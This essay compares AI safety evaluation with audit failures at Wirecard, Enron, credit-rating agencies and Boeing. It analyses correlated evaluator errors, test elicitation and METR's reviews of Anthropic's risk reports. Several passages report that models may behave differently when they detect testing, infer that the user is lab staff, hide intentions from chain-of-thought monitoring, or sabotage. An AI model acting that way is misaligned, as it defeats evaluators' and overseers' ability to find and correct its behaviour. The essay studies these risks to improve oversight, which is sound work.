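The variance measures how much the miss rate differs from one problem to another. The checkers' errors are independent only if the variance is zero, which requires every problem to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most real applications.

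Suppose that 90 per cent of problems are easy and a checker has a 5 per cent chance of missing each one, while the other 10 per cent are hard and a checker has a 90 per cent chance of missing each one.

Average miss rate: (0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.135

Both miss, if errors were independent: 0.135² = 0.018

Both miss, in fact: (0.9 × 0.05²) + (0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.083

Two checkers would both miss 8.3 per cent of problems, compared with 1.8 per cent if their misses were independent. If the first checker misses a problem, there is a two-thirds chance that it is a hard one, so the second checker will probably miss it too.

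The table shows how often all the watchdogs miss the same problem as their number grows. The last column starts lower because the average miss rate in that example is 13.5 per cent.

| Watchdogs | Independent errors | A quarter of misses shared | Some problems hard for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

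When watchdogs all miss a problem because of a forged letter, adding more soon stops helping, but when they miss it because it is hard, adding more keeps helping slowly, since each has only a one in ten chance of catching a hard problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, using five programs instead of one made failures about a hundred times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, failures would have been more than a hundred thousand times rarer. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume the failure rates because nobody had good data.

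The two causes also need different remedies. Fresh evidence would let watchdogs bypass a forged letter, but it won't make a hard problem easier if they all examine it in the same way.

### Who relied on whom at Wirecard

The account by Langenbucher and colleagues suggests that Wirecard's five failed lines of defence were not really independent. Most of the bodies took their information from Wirecard's managers, or from another body that had done so.

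| Who checked | What they relied on |
|---|---|
| EY | The trustee's letters about the bank balances |
| Supervisory board | Reports from Wirecard's managers and from EY |
| FREP | Information that Wirecard's managers chose to provide |
| BaFin | FREP's examination of the accounts |
| Auditor Oversight Body | Yearly inspections of EY, which may not have covered the Wirecard audit |
| Lending banks | EY's published opinion and Wirecard's credit rating |

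EY approved Wirecard's accounts every year from 2009 to 2018. Two groups of banks lent Wirecard large sums in 2018 and 2019. The first group apparently relied on EY's published audit opinion and the credit rating, without insisting on seeing EY's more detailed, unpublished report. The rating agency Moody's classed Wirecard's debt as a safe investment throughout 2019, presumably starting from the same audited accounts. An investor could therefore have counted the audit, the rating and the loans as three separate endorsements, when all three may have depended on the trustee's letters.

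FREP separately examined the 2011 and 2014 accounts in random checks and found no errors. But it depended on management's cooperation, so it could hardly have exposed a fraud by management. Germany had created this system partly in response to Enron. According to research that Langenbucher and colleagues cite, adding FREP probably improved ordinary enforcement. But when a company lied, FREP was one more body relying on that company's own documents.

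EY's own inquiry into a 2016 warning from its whistleblower had the same weakness. The warning included an allegation of attempted bribery of an auditor in India. According to press reports, Wirecard's management oversaw the inquiry and had it shut down.

Relying on somebody else's check is usually sensible. A bank can't audit every company it lends to, and audits exist so that it doesn't have to. But it is a mistake to treat a second opinion as confirmation of the first when it relies on the first.

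*The Wirecard debacle calls for a rethink*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, instead attributes the shared failure to a consensus among the German bodies that they should defend a national success story. This may help explain BaFin's behaviour, but it is less convincing for Moody's, an American company with no obvious reason to protect a German one. Reliance on the same accounts explains the behaviour of both BaFin and Moody's.

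KPMG quickly found that it could not verify Wirecard's cash, which suggests that the fraud was not hard to detect for an investigator who insisted on proof. EY, however, said that even the best audit methods could not have detected it.

Enron's accounts were harder to understand, and the people who read them may well have been confused by the same transactions. But Andersen understood many of the problems. The board and the SEC both relied on Andersen, so its silence made the problems harder for them to discover.

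### What AI evaluators have in common

Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all depend on OpenAI for the models and records they examine there, and OpenAI has set common protocols for their work. If its monitoring records left out some kind of incident, none of the four would find it there. The shared source is well documented, but there is no evidence yet that it has led all four to miss something, and the pilots have only just begun. Brundage and colleagues think the problem is general. At the lower of their four levels of assurance, auditors have to rely more on what the company tells them, and in January 2026 the best existing practice reached only the lowest level.

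Transluce is at least supposed to question some of this material, namely OpenAI's own tests, though OpenAI selects which ones it sees.

Evaluators may also share tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three exercises in which government AI institutes from several countries tested models together. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some others ran their own tests, as Australia did in the later two exercises, but Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing. A lead institute then ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools.

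In that exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A scoring error in Kiswahili would affect everyone who used the shared tool, no matter how many institutes signed the report. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from the records whether the division of work caused the scoring problems, or whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, can spread an error even further because anyone may quote the scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two cases. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This is a documented conflict of interest,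 though it doesn't prove that the score was wrong. Meta also submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to a popular leaderboard, but released a substantially different version to the public. Everyone who used that ranking to judge the public model was relying on the other version's results.

It is harder to show that a shared outlook causes errors. A handful of well-resourced organisations do most of the rigorous outside evaluation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and some share donors or have staff who used to work for the same employers. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues worry that plans for outside evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from the models themselves. If so, all the evaluators might overlook more ordinary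 harm, such as a hiring tool that rejects good applicants. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that evaluators with different donors or past employers would find different problems.

Some problems may be hard for all evaluators, whatever their outlook. A model that behaves differently when its inputs look like a test could mislead every evaluator who relies on tests. People who could find the harder problems are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If no evaluator can afford a specialist in some part of training, they will all be weak on that part.

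### When the checkers are AI models

Researchers have measured correlated failure much better among AI models than among the people who evaluate them. This matters because developers and evaluators increasingly use one model to judge another's answers, and sometimes poll several models for safety.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve.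 As AI checkers improve, people may therefore trust them more even though they are becoming less independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. If there are n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges and an average correlation of 0.206, so it carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges:

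10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies, each answered 91 to 93 per cent of a general set of questions correctly. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues checked whether the correlation arose because some questions were harder, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They used a group of weaker models to measure difficulty, and adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation among the stronger ones. This points towards something the strong models share, such as training data or methods. But the experiment did not show what that was, and a question that is easy for a weak model may not be easy for a strong one.

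This evidence gives a reason to be wary of using a developer's own model to evaluate that developer, though it doesn't measure how often AI evaluators miss dangerous behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. If an evaluator used an OpenAI model to search OpenAI's records, that model might have the same blind spots as the model under review. It isn't clear how often evaluators use a developer's own model in this way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise records too sensitive for auditors to read directly. The auditors might then never see the passages that the summary left out.

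### Making watchdogs differ

Two checkers who use different methods can do even better than independent ones. Take the earlier example, but suppose that the second checker's method has its own blind spot, a different tenth of problems. Each still misses 13.5 per cent on average, but now no problem is hard for both:

(0.8 × 0.05²) + (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.011

Two checkers with different blind spots would both miss only 1.1 per cent of problems, compared with 8.3 per cent for two with the same blind spot. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee's work, likewise found that diverse methods make joint failure less likely. Goodfire's method does differ from METR's, because Goodfire studies what happens inside OpenAI's models, while METR's assessment relies mostly on transcripts and monitoring records.

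A weak watchdog can be worth adding if it tends to miss different problems from the existing one. Suppose the first watchdog misses 20 per cent of problems. Adding a second that misses 10 per cent, all of which the first also misses, leaves 10 per cent undetected. Adding one that misses 40 per cent, but independently of the first, leaves 8 per cent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument about layers of technical protection for AI, and advises researchers to prefer techniques that fail differently, even over some that fail less often.

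Methods that look different may still fail in the same way. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 incident at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both electric-motor-driven and turbine-driven backup pumps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. It tested only two decision models, so others might differ more.

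When several watchdogs rely on the same source, collecting separate evidence addresses the problem more directly. Wirecard's banks could have asked for proof of the cash instead of another opinion on the accounts. An AI evaluator could test a released model through an ordinary customer account, or collect reports of failures from businesses that use it, without asking the developer for anything. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. If only the developer's staff use a model, all the evidence comes from the company, and an evaluator can at best compare several kinds, such as logs, its own tests and conversations with employees.

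Evaluators should also publish their disagreements, because the majority view can be wrong more often than the average evaluator. Suppose that 60 per cent of checkers would miss a certain problem. A majority of three randomly chosen checkers will miss it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 68 per cent. But all three will miss it only 22 per cent of the time, and all five only 8 per cent. So extra checkers help if any one of them can report the problem publicly, but they make a miss more likely if the public hears only the majority's view. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave the three leading models questions about safety. The models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority answer was right only 68 per cent.

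Letting anyone raise the alarm will produce more false alarms. If four evaluators each wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe models, and their errors are independent, 19 per cent of safe models will face at least one false alarm, which somebody then has to investigate. Langenbucher and colleagues suggest that supervisors increase their scrutiny in stages as a warning comes to look more credible. This would have been a better response to Wirecard's critics than filing a criminal complaint against them.

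### What a second look costs

France requires some companies to have two auditors, but Langenbucher and colleagues think two full audits would cost too much. They suggest considering a limited second opinion, in which a firm outside the four largest would review how the main auditor did its work. That review might reveal that the main auditor had not written to the bank, but it would be less useful if the reviewer accepted the same trustee letters.

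Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid unnecessary duplication in AI evaluation too, and the forged-letter example partly supports them. A second watchdog cuts the share of problems that everyone misses from 20 to 7.3 per cent, but a third cuts it only to 5.3 and a fourth to 5.1. With three in place, halving the share of misses that come from the letter would help far more than adding a fourth, cutting the figure to 3.0 per cent.

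But avoiding duplication altogether would leave only one watchdog for each problem. OpenAI's four assessors mostly answer different questions. This saves effort and covers more ground, but if Transluce misjudges one of OpenAI's tests for deception, there may be nobody else checking that test. A reasonable compromise would be for two evaluators to examine the most dangerous possibilities separately, with different methods, and to divide up the rest.

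Measuring how much evaluators' errors overlap would require several of them to examine the same model without conferring. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find the mistakes that AI judges share. A government institute could do something similar by planting known flaws in a model and recording which evaluators found them. This would test evaluators only on flaws that somebody already understands well enough to plant.

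## What changes when nobody knows the true answer?

The main objection to comparing AI developers with Enron and Wirecard is that nobody can look up the answers to many of the most important questions about frontier AI. A bank could say whether Wirecard's cash existed, but nobody has a record of whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or of how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

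The objection doesn't apply to whether a safeguard works as its developer describes. That question usually has a definite answer, and an auditor with access to the logs could look for it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But the more important question is often what a model could do in the wrong hands, and the developer may know little more about that than the auditor.

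### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that passes can do the task, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have held back, or may have been tested in a way that didn't bring the ability out.

Suppose two honest teams give the same model the same 100 hacking tasks. The model has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each attempt on half of the tasks, and a 1 per cent chance on the other half. One team allows a single attempt per task. The other puts more effort into elicitation, allowing ten attempts per task and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds.

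One attempt: (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.16

Ten attempts: 0.5 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 0.53

The teams report 16 and 53 per cent, and an audit of their records would find nothing false in either report. Which score is more useful depends on the danger, because a hacker can often try again after failing, but some dangerous procedures have to be done right the first time. Better tools or further training might also raise the score above 53 per cent.

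Anthropic and METR disagreed in this way over Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025. Anthropic wrote that the model often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought it plausible that a very expensive set-up could make Opus 4 reliable on software tasks lasting an hour, for example by running the model 1,000 times and taking a vote. Voting can help because right answers match each other, while wrong ones tend to differ. If the right answer comes up in 30 per cent of runs and no wrong answer comes up in more than 10 per cent, the vote will almost always pick the right one.

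METR did not run this experiment. It also thought a good result would be only weak evidence that the model could sabotage anything, because the set-up would be impractical and the ability still modest. The disagreement was about what Anthropic would have measured with a much larger budget, since nobody disputed what it had measured.

Tests also stop being useful when models pass nearly all of them. A perfect score shows the minimum a model can do, but it can't support a claim that the model falls short of a dangerous level. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had stopped being useful for this reason, so the company relied mainly on asking 16 employees for their opinions.

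Testing how a model behaves has a different limit. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With a million uses a day, 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 daily incidents. This figure assumes that the tests resemble real use. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user to be. They tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to detect in newer models, whose written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user.

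### Acting before the answer is in

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, to Opus 4, although it said it had not established that the model required them. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that danger, as it had for earlier models. In one of the company's trials, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. That is worrying, though someone with a better plan would still be some way from having a weapon.

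The decision was sensible because an unnecessary safeguard costs money and blocks some legitimate questions, while a missing one could contribute to many deaths. A financial auditor's going-concern opinion is slightly similar, because the auditor can issue one without predicting bankruptcy.

An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic ran the trial it described and turned the safeguards on, but could not have certified Opus 4 as either dangerous or safe. A rule based on ruling dangers out also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what evidence is good enough. A developer in a hurry might accept rather weak evidence without lying.

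### Telling fraud from error and disagreement

When a developer's claim is doubtful, somebody may have lied, made a mistake or read uncertain evidence differently from the critics. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing sharply distinguishes error from fraud, and that fraud requires more rigorous detection. AI evaluators also need a category for reasonable disagreement, because many of their questions require judgement.

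| | What has happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Somebody says what they know to be false, or hides what they have a duty to disclose, so that others will rely on it | Forged documents, or private records showing that the speaker knew better |
| Honest error | Somebody believes a false statement | The same mistake in internal records, and a correction once somebody points it out |
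| Reasonable disagreement | People weigh uncertain evidence differently | A gap that remains after everyone has seen the same evidence, and that they can trace to a particular assumption |

None of these signs is conclusive. A liar may correct the record quickly once caught, and a run of mistakes that all favour the company suggests bias at the very least. But one can often learn a lot by giving both sides the same evidence and seeing whether they still disagree.

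METR has done roughly this with Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published at least five reviews of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low.

The 2025 review uncovered what looks like an honest error. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained Opus 4 to make its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, look acceptable. A model trained this way might learn to leave out bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. To check for misrepresentation, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

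The survey of 16 employees contained another error. Anthropic asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It then wrote that none believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five employees had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with all five, but one never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Anthropic itself had told METR about the missing answer, which makes a cover-up unlikely.

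The error did favour Anthropic, though, and so did the method, because the company followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, they had no chance to say so. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, and rated this a minor issue.

METR was more concerned about the answers employees could choose from. The lowest was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. The result would have looked the same whether every employee thought the chance was 40 per cent or zero. Anthropic could truthfully report that almost everyone had chosen the lowest answer, and readers would still know very little about the risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent.

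METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

Anthropic and METR still disagreed on some other points after exchanging evidence. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when told to. METR replied that training might teach a model to act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down. That possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still thought the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. During the review, METR's list shrank from six significant issues to three and from 17 minor ones to nine, although some of the remaining issues were new. None of them was serious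 enough to change the overall conclusion.

### Just below two

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 was harder to classify. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

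In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was not a lie, because it was consistent with the company's own best estimate. But "about two, and possibly more" would have given readers a different impression. Nobody knew the true figure, but METR could find out what Anthropic privately believed by comparing two documents. Fraud investigators use this kind of check, and it works even when the underlying science is uncertain.

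METR's attempt to measure the acceleration at Anthropic shows that inside access can still leave a wide range of estimates. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the company would make a year's worth of its earlier progress in about eleven months, and at 2.9 in about four. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

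METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also quite unsure how to combine it. At Anthropic's request, METR left out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

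Redactions like these do more harm than they would in an ordinary audit. If a bank confirms a balance, shareholders can use the answer without reading the bank's letter. But outsiders can't judge an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 without knowing the reasons for it. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, set out a better standard about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks that, as far as possible, they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

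### Was Enron a matter of judgement?

The contrast with finance is weaker for Enron than for Wirecard, because much of Enron's reported profit rested on estimates. Enron used mark-to-market accounting, which records a contract at its current value, including the profit it is expected to bring in over its whole life. For example, if Enron signed a 20-year contract to supply gas, expected to earn $10 million a year from it and discounted future money at 10 per cent a year, it could record a profit of about $85 million on signing. If it expected $6 million a year, it could record only about $51 million. Nobody in 2000 knew what the price of gas would be in 2015, so honest accountants might have disagreed about which estimate was right.

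Malcolm Gladwell based his 2007 *New Yorker* essay "Open Secrets" on a borrowed distinction between puzzles, which people solve by finding a missing fact, and mysteries, which require them to make sense of facts they already have. He thought Enron was more of a mystery. He relied mainly on Jonathan Weil, a reporter who had read the company's public filings in 2000 and noticed how much of its profit was money it had not yet received. Without these unrealised gains, Enron would have made a loss in the second quarter of that year. Weil said Enron's executives accepted his numbers but disputed what they meant.

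Jonathan Macey, the law professor who had compared Andersen's clients with those of other firms, made the related argument that disclosure works only if the market has professionals who can understand what a company discloses. He thought that in Enron's case those professionals had failed. *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (Hill, 2011) offers some support for this. It quotes Senator Joseph Lieberman's complaint that analysts at the rating agency Standard & Poor's had not read Enron's proxy statement, a document sent to shareholders before a vote, and did not even know what it might contain.

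The criminal convictions are a strong reply to Gladwell. The jury found Jeffrey Skilling guilty of lying to Enron's auditors as well as of securities fraud. Andrew Fastow had secretly agreed with a colleague that his own partnerships would not lose money on certain deals with Enron. Enron left this agreement out of its public filings, so no one could have discovered it by reading them. Yet the agreement determined whether the partnerships bore any risk, and so whether the accounts were right. An estimate can be a lie if the person who makes it doesn't believe it.

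But Gladwell and Macey are right that a careful reader could have learned from Enron's filings that its profits were shaky. That matters for AI because oversight proposals often ask developers to publish more. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long. Publishing a report that long won't achieve much if nobody outside the company has the time and skill to question it.

### Ratings that were opinions

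Credit ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis may be a better comparison than either fraud. Banks bundled many mortgages together and sold the income in slices. The safest slice lost money only after defaults had wiped out the others. Its rating was a judgement about how likely that was.

Suppose the safest slice loses money only if more than 20 of 100 borrowers default, and each borrower has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the slice will lose money less than once in ten million times. Now suppose there is a one in 20 chance of a national slump in house prices, during which 43 per cent of borrowers default, and that only 3 per cent default otherwise. The average stays the same:

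(0.05 × 43) + (0.95 × 3) = 5 per cent

But the slice will now lose money about one time in 20. The rating depends almost entirely on the chance of a slump, which nobody could look up in 2006. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating that year were later downgraded.

According to Hill, critics mostly blamed the rating agencies' mistakes on incompetence after Enron, but after 2008 they mostly blamed corruption, because the companies whose securities the agencies rated also paid them. Hill thinks the agencies mostly deceived themselves, with a good deal of recklessness and some real corruption.

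Hill observes that the agencies also took fees from companies for rating ordinary bonds, yet few people thought those ratings were compromised. So the conflict of interest seems to have done the most damage where the right answer was least certain. Hill has other explanations too: mortgage securities brought in far more business, and growing competition from a third agency, Fitch, meant that clients could credibly threaten to leave. But if uncertainty does give bias more room, an AI evaluator's independence matters more because nobody knows what a model can do.

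Moody's also discovered that it had misapplied its model and given one type of instrument too high a rating. It then changed the model so that the rating would stay high. The original error may well have been innocent, but changing the model to protect the result was not. An evaluator who looked only for errors in the final version of the model might have missed what happened.

### Four seconds

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which supervises American aviation, had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96 per cent of the plane's parts itself. In internal surveys,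 39 per cent of the employees in this role reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

The FAA maintains that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, because it closely oversees the people to whom it delegates and stays directly involved in testing new features. The same arrangement can be described as self-certification or as closely supervised delegation. But close oversight requires the FAA to know which new features matter, and Boeing was the one that understood MCAS.

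Much of what went wrong was bad judgement. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed "faulty technical assumptions" by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. One assumption was about how quickly pilots react. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will react to a failure of this kind within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this result. It had no duty to do so, and the committee argued that such a duty should exist.

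Boeing's position looks a lot like that of an AI developer. Nobody could predict how every pilot would react, just as nobody can predict how every user will treat a new model. But Boeing had a test result that contradicted an assumption on which the plane's safety depended, and it kept that result to itself. A duty to report such results might have caught this, while a rule against false statements would not have. An auditor could check whether a company complied with that duty without knowing how safe the plane was.

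The 737 MAX failure involved more than poor judgement. Investigators also found "deception by the company" (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them the following year. A company can therefore admit fraud without a court convicting any individual, and a supervisor that waited for a conviction before fixing the certification process would not have got one.

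The FAA has since found a good way to check Boeing's judgement. From September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's took weekly turns doing the final safety checks on new planes. In July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume certifying finished planes because both groups had been reaching similar findings, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026). AI developers and evaluators could take turns similarly. But these checks mostly test whether each plane is fit to fly as designed. Two inspectors can agree that it is and still share a mistaken assumption about the design, as they would have with MCAS.

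So AI supervisors can probably learn more from the ratings and the 737 MAX than from Wirecard. In both cases, people made uncertain judgements under commercial pressure, and some of them then hid or adjusted evidence that the judgements were wrong. Wirecard's managers reported money that did not exist, which involved no uncertain judgement.

### What a hunt for liars gets wrong

An oversight system designed only to catch the next Wirecard would mostly look for false statements, which would give developers a reason to say as little as possible. Cotra already finds their claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it thought about safety before releasing a system. An auditor could confirm this and the public would learn nothing,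 so they want auditors to compare developers with outside standards as well as with their own claims. Such a system would also miss problems the developer hadn't noticed, such as an eleven-month gap in a classifier.

Pass-or-fail opinions are a poor fit too. METR thought the February 2026 risk report reached the right conclusion but gave inadequate evidence for it. A pass would have hidden the weak evidence, and a fail would have suggested a danger that METR did not believe in. Instead, METR graded each main claim separately on how well it was reasoned, whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, and whether METR agreed with it.

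Evaluators could also publish probabilities and let others compare them with what happens. If an evaluator gives 50 predictions a 10 per cent chance each, about five should come true. If 15 do, its estimates are too low. METR similarly recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance before testing them. Such checks work for benchmark results and minor incidents, which are common. They won't show whether anyone is good at predicting catastrophes, because there should be too few catastrophes to judge by.

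The most harmful mistake would be to treat dissent as a sign of guilt. For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR a draft critique that one of its own teams had written of its risk report. In August 2026 it let METR read private doubts that it had left out of the public version. In a fraud trial, a prosecutor might present documents like these as proof that the company knew better. But honest researchers write down doubts and criticisms all the time, and if these can later be used as evidence of guilt, managers will discourage people from writing them.

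Anthropic has so far tolerated some public disagreement. It could have vetoed two reviews of its risk reporting. In the first, METR reviewed the February report and called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the second. Misalignment here means that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Despite METR's criticism, Anthropic redacted neither review and published no counter-accusation.

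Even when nobody knows the true answer, managers still need to respond to staff who disagree with them. At Boeing, according to Brundage and colleagues, managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns, because they put the company's schedule first. An auditor who found a similar concern in an AI developer's files should ask what the managers did next, and whether they had evidence for overruling it or only wanted to meet a release date.

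## Do AI companies or their models conceal anything?

AI developers keep a lot from the public, but nobody has shown that one of them lied about safety as Wirecard lied about its cash. No court or regulator appears to have found that a frontier developer made a false safety statement. This is weak evidence of honesty, because FREP examined Wirecard's accounts twice and found no errors. There is better evidence that AI models sometimes give a false impression of how they behave, a problem Wirecard's auditors never faced.

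### Secrets, delays and lies

A developer can keep secrets in good faith if it has a lawful reason and says it is withholding something. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. They report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Selective or late disclosure is more suspect. In April 2025 Google published a safety report on its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks after people had begun using the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome". *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that the model's release broke promises Google had made to governments in 2024, though this allegation is not an official finding.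 Google's later report on Gemini 3 mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers couldn't check who they were, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out.

Deliberate deception would be worse still. The table sorts the main cases, including some from earlier sections.

| Case | Kind of withholding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR left out its most informative evidence at Anthropic's request | Announced secrecy | Strong, because METR said so |
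| Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report weeks late | Late disclosure | Strong on the delay, weak on the motive |
| Google did not name Gemini 3's outside testers | Selective disclosure | Strong on the omission, weak on the motive |
| Anthropic left its doubts about "a factor of 2" out of the public report | Selective disclosure | Strong, because METR read both versions |
| Anthropic told Philadelphia police about a false tip after 81 days | Mostly late detection | Fairly strong |
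| Anthropic and OpenAI hold much stronger models that are hard to control | Unclear | Moderate, from insiders |
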